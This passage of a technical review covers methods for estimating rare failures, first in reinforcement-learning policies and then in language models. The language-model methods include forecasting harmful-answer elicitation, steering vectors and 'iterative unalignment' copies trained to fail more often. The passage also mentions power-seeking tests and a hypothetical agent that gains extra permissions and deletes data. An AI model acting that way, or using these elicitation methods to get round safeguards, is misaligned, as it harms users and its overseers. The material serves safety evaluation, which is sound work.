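The two 2026 studies also scored testing methods differently. Kang and colleagues counted every distinct crash, so a fuzzer could keep adding to its total after finding the first one. An initial condition close to a group of failures has high sensitivity because a small change can turn success into failure, so MDPFuzz returns to it repeatedly. Lin and colleagues stopped at the first failure, so MDPFuzz got no credit for finding more failures nearby.

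The two studies used different versions of MDPFuzz. Kang and colleagues used an updated version, citing the finding that simpler guidance works better than the coverage model. Lin and colleagues kept the coverage model on every task except Humanoid, where it was too slow. The difference affects testing time more than the number of tests. On Cart Pole, MDPFuzz took about 0.2 seconds per test, compared with 0.03 seconds for random testing.

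The policies that Lin and colleagues tested also failed less often, at rates between 0.056% and 0.226%. When a policy fails 1.6% of the time, a first batch of 1,000 random tests contains about 16 failures, so a search can begin near the edge of a failing region. Lin and colleagues instead gave MDPFuzz and CureFuzz a pool of 2,000 starts from which the policy had always succeeded.

The scores leave out those preparatory tests. Filling the pool would itself find a failure 99% of the time on Cart Pole and 67% on Mountain Car. Adding the 2,000 tests to MDPFuzz's winning average of 96 on Mountain Car gives almost the same total as random testing.

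### Learned predictors with 50 tests

Xu and colleagues compared methods on a much smaller budget, with 50 simulator tests per run and ten repeats. Their failure predictor, DreamTest, learns a model of how the policy acts and how the environment responds from the training log. It scores an initial condition by simulating several episodes in this model and estimating how likely they are to end in failure.

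In a parking task with a failure rate of about 1.4%, MDPFuzz and random testing each found an average of 0.5 new failures per run of 50 tests. MDPFuzz without its coverage model found 0.7. The best version of DreamTest found 14.5, and the best predictor that used only the initial condition found 11.2. Fifty tests are too few for a fuzzer to learn from its own results, whereas the predictors had already learned from about 5,000 training episodes.

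The gap between predictors was less clear on other tasks. On a humanoid task, DreamTest's best result was 21.5 failures and its closest rival's was 17.6, but the difference was not significant. On the DonkeyCar driving task, the figures were 12.2 and 6.8. The driving policy failed in about 12.8% of the logged situations, so 50 random tests would find about 6.4 failures, almost as many as the strongest rival predictor found.

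Xu and colleagues also excluded from their failure count any initial condition that the training log already recorded as a failure, so replaying old failures scored zero. In Biagiola and Tonella's earlier comparison, which counted such repeats, replay had been the best method for parking. When Xu and colleagues reran the logged parking situations with the final policy, roughly 60% of the recorded failures no longer occurred. A predictor scored against the old labels could therefore look accurate while predicting the failures of earlier versions of the policy instead of the final one.

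### Failures rarer than any of these

None of these comparisons involves failures rare enough to make random testing impractical. Random testing should find its first crash after 14 to 91 tests on average for Kang and colleagues' policies, and after about 440 to 1,800 for Lin and colleagues'. The humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes is around 60 times as reliable as the best of these policies. A method that wins by running tests quickly gains much less when nearly every test succeeds, and a predictor that learns from past failures may have few to learn from.

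The studies also leave out importance sampling, adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling. MORLOT is the closest to adaptive stress testing because its adversary acts throughout the episode, but its reward does not depend on how likely the disturbances are. The comparisons therefore cannot show whether a fuzzer would find a likely failure sooner than the omitted methods.

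## Rare failures in language models

A language model is also a sequential policy. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one complete response. Developers train many language models partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding responses that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. A rare response can be a failure, such as instructions for making a weapon or a wrong answer to an easy question. If a model answers a million requests a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about once a day.

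Testing a language model differs from testing a robot partly because the model's actions are discrete, and there are far more of them than in most games. GPT-2 Small chooses from 50,257 tokens, so it has about $10^{47}$ possible responses of ten tokens. A tester cannot move a response slightly closer to failure, as one can with a robot's starting lean. However, a tester with access to the model's output probabilities can calculate exactly how likely any response is, whereas the probability of a gust or a sensor error has to be estimated with a model that may be wrong. Language models also lack a natural robustness score, since a refusal to explain how to build a bomb has no obvious equivalent of a miss distance.

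The prompt is the initial condition, and the random sampling of tokens is part of $Z$, the randomness that follows. Some studies estimate how often random prompts cause a failure, and others estimate how often a single prompt does.

### Probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a random prompt would make a model output a particular target token. The models always chose the top-ranked token, so only the prompt varied. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial prompt distributions, such as strings of independently drawn Python tokens. The targets had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, so random testing would miss even the most common targets about half the time.

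They compared two approaches, importance sampling and activation extrapolation. Importance sampling searches for prompts that produce the target, then reweights them. Activation extrapolation does not look for such prompts. Its better version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits the network's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different prompts as if they were independent. With $n$ prompts, this gives $n^2$ artificial states, and the estimated probability is the share of these states that would produce the target.

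Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but Wu and Hilton see a reason to keep working on extrapolation. If a model scrambles its input like a cryptographic hash function, finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate.

The reference values for the rarest targets were rough. They came from about 4.3 billion random prompts, in which a one-in-a-billion token would appear about four times, for a standard error of nearly 50%. The scoring also favoured caution. If $\hat p$ is the estimate, the loss was

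$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1,$$

which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester would not have.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) proposed a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. They also adapted multilevel splitting to the network's internal states, which are continuous, so small random moves are possible again. When the loss penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat QLD on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the loss strongly penalised underestimates, QLD could do better because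 it tends to overestimate.

All of this work concerns single tokens. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about one token could filter it out, and that the failures that matter usually involve long responses or actions.

### Forecasting from smaller tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict what a model will do on many more prompts than a tester can try, such as whether any of 100,000 prompts will produce a harmful answer when 1,000 have not. A single response shows only whether the model failed that time, but each prompt has an elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. This probability is a continuous score, even for prompts that have never caused a failure. When the behaviour is producing a specific harmful sentence, the tester can calculate the elicitation probability by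 multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens.

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large $n$,

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are positive constants. They fit these constants to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extrapolate. In an invented example, $Q$ is $10^{-8}$ at $n=100$ and $10^{-4}$ at $n=1{,}000$. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in $n$, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ at 10,000 prompts and $10^{-1}$ at 100,000.

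The formula comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. It applies here only if the scores have a type of tail called Gumbel and the top ten scores already fall in that tail. The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Users who adapt their attacks to the model break that assumption.

To test the method, the researchers generated prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler statistical model. They report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders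 of magnitude on average. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler model.

Forecasts were more accurate for multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as power-seeking, with an average error of 0.05 in the probability itself. But choosing an answer is not the same as taking the action. The forecasts also covered deployments at most about a thousand times as large as the test, while a popular model answers billions of requests.

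### The cross-entropy method on question templates

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the failures that remain on benchmarks where models already score close to 100%. "Five nines" means a success rate of 99.999%, or 10 failures per million questions, compared with 1,000 per million at 99.9%.

The experiment used nine school mathematics problems, turned into templates with blanks for names, objects and numbers. In one, a juggler has some number of balls, a fraction of them are golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. The model has to work out the number of blue golf balls. Filling the blanks at random gives the operating distribution $P$, with about 100,000 questions per template. The models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered each question between 4 and 24 times, and the question counted as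 a failure if the majority answer was wrong.

The failures clustered on a few values. For gpt-oss-20b, 82% of failures on the juggling template had 2/7 as the fraction of blue balls, although this was one of 31 possible fractions. The model therefore failed on questions with 2/7 about 25 times as often as on the average question, though still only about 1% of the time. In one failure, it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

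To exploit this, Kim and colleagues give each blank its own probability distribution and adjust it with ten rounds of the cross-entropy method. They keep only the questions that the model failed, rather than the worst-scoring part of each batch. For each blank, they calculate each value's weighted share of those failures and move the distribution 10% of the way towards those shares. If a batch has no failures, the distributions stay the same. If 2/7 accounts for 82% of the failures in every round, its probability rises from 3% to a little over half.

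The researchers then estimate the failure probability by importance sampling. As a safeguard, they sample from a mixture of the learned distribution $Q$ and the original distribution $P$, as described earlier for starting poses. The mixture is $(1-\lambda)Q+\lambda P$, with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.5.

The method works here with a binary failure signal because it can learn from the failures themselves. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, a batch of 100,000 questions contains about 100 failures. Each failure provides evidence about every blank separately, and most blanks have at most a few dozen possible values, so 100 failures are enough to reveal a strong pattern. But for a model with true five-nines reliability, a batch of that size would contain only one failure on average, and the first rounds would be little more than random testing.

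The table shows the number of questions random testing needed divided by the number the method needed for an equally narrow confidence interval, with $\lambda=0.1$. The method's count includes the questions used to learn the proposal.

| Model and template | Answers per question | Failure rate | Reduction in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 8 | 0.127% | 2.8 times |
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 16 | 0.095% | 156 times |
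| Gemini, popcorn | 16 | 2.59% | none |
| Qwen, fruit harvest | 16 | 0.308% | 17 times |
| Qwen, popcorn | 16 | 4.47% | 1.2 times |
| gpt-oss, juggling | 24 | 0.034% | 4.5 times |

The 156-fold reduction is exceptional. The median reduction was 4.6-fold across the 17 combinations of model and template that had failures at the largest number of answers. The Gemini result depends on a single multiplication. With 16 answers per question, the paper's measure of concentration implies that nearly all failures were on questions with the numbers 35 and 43, which appear together in one question in 540. With eight answers, failures were more scattered and the reduction was much smaller.

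Because each blank has its own distribution, the proposal cannot represent combinations of values. If a model failed only on 35 × 43 and 20 × 17, the method would also learn to sample 35 × 17 and 20 × 43, and about half of the samples it concentrated on these four problems would find no failure.

Majority voting changes what the test measures by removing scattered errors and leaving systematic ones. This makes failures rarer but easier to find. On a template about mixing sugar and water, Qwen's failure rate fell from 0.295% with 4 answers to 0.020% with 16. Someone who asks the question only once doesn't get this protection, and Kim and colleagues expect their method to be less effective for single answers.

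Despite the paper's title, the lowest failure rate it estimates is 0.017%, or 17 times the five-nines level of 0.001%. Where a model never failed in a million draws, the paper gives an upper limit of 5.3 failures per million. But those draws reused 16 to 40 stored answers per question to save computation, so they were not a million independent tests and the limit may be too low.

The estimates can still separate models that look equally good on an ordinary benchmark. On a template about fish, with 16 answers per question, the failure rate was 0.025% for gpt-oss, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen.

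### Steering a copy of the model

Another approach is to keep the prompt fixed and modify a copy of the model so that it fails more often. The tester samples responses from the copy and weights each one by a product of ratios, as with disturbances at every step of an episode. Each token contributes one ratio, which is the original model's probability of choosing that token divided by the copy's.

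Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made a steered copy of a model by adding a vector to its internal activations, calculated as the difference between the average activations on safe and unsafe examples. They tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but with 74% of them at least once in 10,000 randomly sampled responses. Estimates from the steered copies matched those from random sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The comparison cannot check very small probabilities, because a failure with a probability of one in 10,000 would be expected only once in 10,000 responses.

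Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, go further by training the copy's weights, and need no examples of the failure. Suppose that the copy fails with probability $r$. For $N$ responses, the variance of the estimate divided by $p^2$ is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

The first term is large if the copy rarely fails. In the second, $\chi^2$ measures how much the copy's mix of failures differs from the original model's. The ideal copy always fails, and produces each kind of failure in its natural proportion. Iterative unalignment tries to approach this as follows:

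1. Add a small set of trainable weights to a copy of the model.
2. Generate 128 responses from the copy.
3. Adjust the trainable weights to increase $S-\lambda R$. Here $S$ is a score that rises as the failure becomes more likely, and $R$ measures how far the copy's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's, added up over the response.
4. Increase $\lambda$ if the importance weights are too unequal, and reduce it if they are more even than necessary.
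5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds.
6. Freeze the copy, generate new responses and estimate $p$ from their weights.

The score $S$ replaces the missing robustness score. If the event is that a certain word appears, $S$ is the average log-probability of that word at each position, which is informative even when the word never appears. The score does not have to match the failure exactly. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data. A score for the delete command alone could still help, because every such failure includes that command. Responses that contain the command but are not failures only waste samples. A score that ignores some kinds of failure is more dangerous, because the copy may never produce them.

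### Savings from iterative unalignment

Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. They chose mostly harmless events, such as a particular token appearing after "Once upon a time", because they could measure their true probabilities accurately. For each response, they added up the model's probability of choosing the token next at every position until the token appeared. Every response therefore contributes to the estimate of the true probability, even if the token never appears in it. With about a million responses, the standard error was 0.74% for a token with a probability of four in a billion.

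The next table shows how many GPT-2 responses each method needed for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. The last column compares total computing time, including training. The first two rows are averages over ten events.

| Event | Probability | Random sampling | Iterative unalignment | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, 10-token response | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 |
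| One token, 50-token response | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 |
| "the", "was", "connect", in order | $1.3\times10^{-6}$ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
| "the", "was", "connect", any order | $3.7\times10^{-6}$ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 |
| "the", "was", "and", in order | 0.26% | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |

The accuracy target is loose enough that random sampling meets it after about $3/p$ responses, when the chance of having seen the event at least once reaches 95%. For the rare single tokens, though, the overall speed-up was still above 800 when the target was tightened to a factor of about three.

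Training the copy for ten-token responses took as long as generating about 46,000 ordinary ones. The method therefore saves time on single tokens only if they are rarer than about one in 15,000. In the last row of the table, random sampling is almost 60 times faster. The savings were also smaller for events that can happen in more ways, such as three words in any order.

On Gemma-2, the method needed 1,445 responses for single tokens in the same range of probabilities, about four times as many as on GPT-2. Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2's larger vocabulary (256,000 tokens) may be part of the reason.

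The classical cross-entropy method did badly when the researchers used it to train the same kind of copy. In 64,000 responses, a token with a probability of 11 in a million appeared once, as did a token with a probability of 1.8 in a million. Unlike the template study, this test ranked responses on a continuous score. The method probably did worse here than in the template study because even a small set of trainable weights has far more numbers to fit than the handful of blanks in a template.

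Yang and colleagues also tried a Markov chain Monte Carlo method that repeatedly rewrites the end of a response. In 128,000 responses per token, it never produced any of three tokens with probabilities below two in a million. The copies trained by iterative unalignment produced the same tokens in 26% to 35% of responses.

### When the copy misses a kind of failure

A copy that fails often can still give a confident underestimate, as the failure predictor did when it missed crouched falls. For example, training might make one kind of harmful answer common but leave another as rare as before, so the estimate would almost always leave out the second kind.

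The penalty $R$ discourages the copy from concentrating on a few responses, but it cannot recover a kind of failure that the score does not capture. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that checking the observed weights can miss failures that nobody has observed.

The choice of accuracy measure can also hide the problem. Estimates for a token with a probability of about one in 10 billion were widely scattered and usually too low. Yet this token showed the largest improvement over random sampling in relative mean squared error, because relative error penalises underestimates lightly. Yang and colleagues therefore measure error in orders of magnitude and treat an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

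Mixing in the original distribution gives less protection than it does for question templates. Angell and colleagues can mix the original model into the copy at each token. If the original's share is 10%, each token's weight is at most 10, but the weight of a 50-token response could in principle reach $10^{50}$. Choosing between the two models once, at the start of each response, would limit the response's weight to 10, but failures that the copy misses would still be about as rare as before.

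Two other 2026 methods work in stages. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, so they don't need a steered copy. They periodically use the model's internal representations to identify partial responses that seem more likely to end in the rare event, and shift the sampling budget towards them. They report that this is more efficient and reliable than random sampling on safety-related tasks.

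*SCARCE* (2026) adapts subset simulation to the hidden states of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that screens text for safety, to estimate the probability of successful attacks. Any such probability depends on the assumed share of hostile users, just as the probability of failure in Go depends on the opponents. *SCARCE* makes this assumption explicit by including the share as an adjustable parameter.

### Agents that use tools

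Language models increasingly work as agents, which run code, edit files and call other software over many steps. Yang and colleagues give such agents as the main reason for their research, but their experiments use responses of at most 50 tokens and no tools. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) addresses testing tool-using agents. It argues for giving more test runs to tasks where rare, serious failures are more likely. It also notes that none of the papers it cites on rare-event simulation studies language-model agents.

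The mathematics of importance sampling extends to agents. As long as the tools behave the same way in the test as in operation, the probability of each tool's reply appears in both the numerator and denominator of the weight and cancels out. The length of an agent's run is a bigger obstacle, because small differences between the original model and the copy can compound over thousands of tokens.

A tester could avoid this by using the copy only for a few critical decisions and the original model for everything else, much as the trained traffic intervened only at dangerous moments. Angell and colleagues already use a simple version, in which the copy writes the first few tokens of a response and the original model finishes it. For an agent, the tester would first have to identify the critical decisions, which may come hours into a task.

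The template method may be easier to try because it needs only the agent's results, not its weights. A tester could vary details of a task, such as file names, permissions and error messages, and learn which values lead to failure. This would help only if an agent's failures cluster as the arithmetic mistakes did. Kim and colleagues did not test whether agents' failures do.

Checking any of these methods on agents would also take a lot of computation. Estimating a one-in-a-million failure rate to within 10% by random testing takes about 100 million runs, and a single agent run can involve thousands of tokens and many calls to other software.
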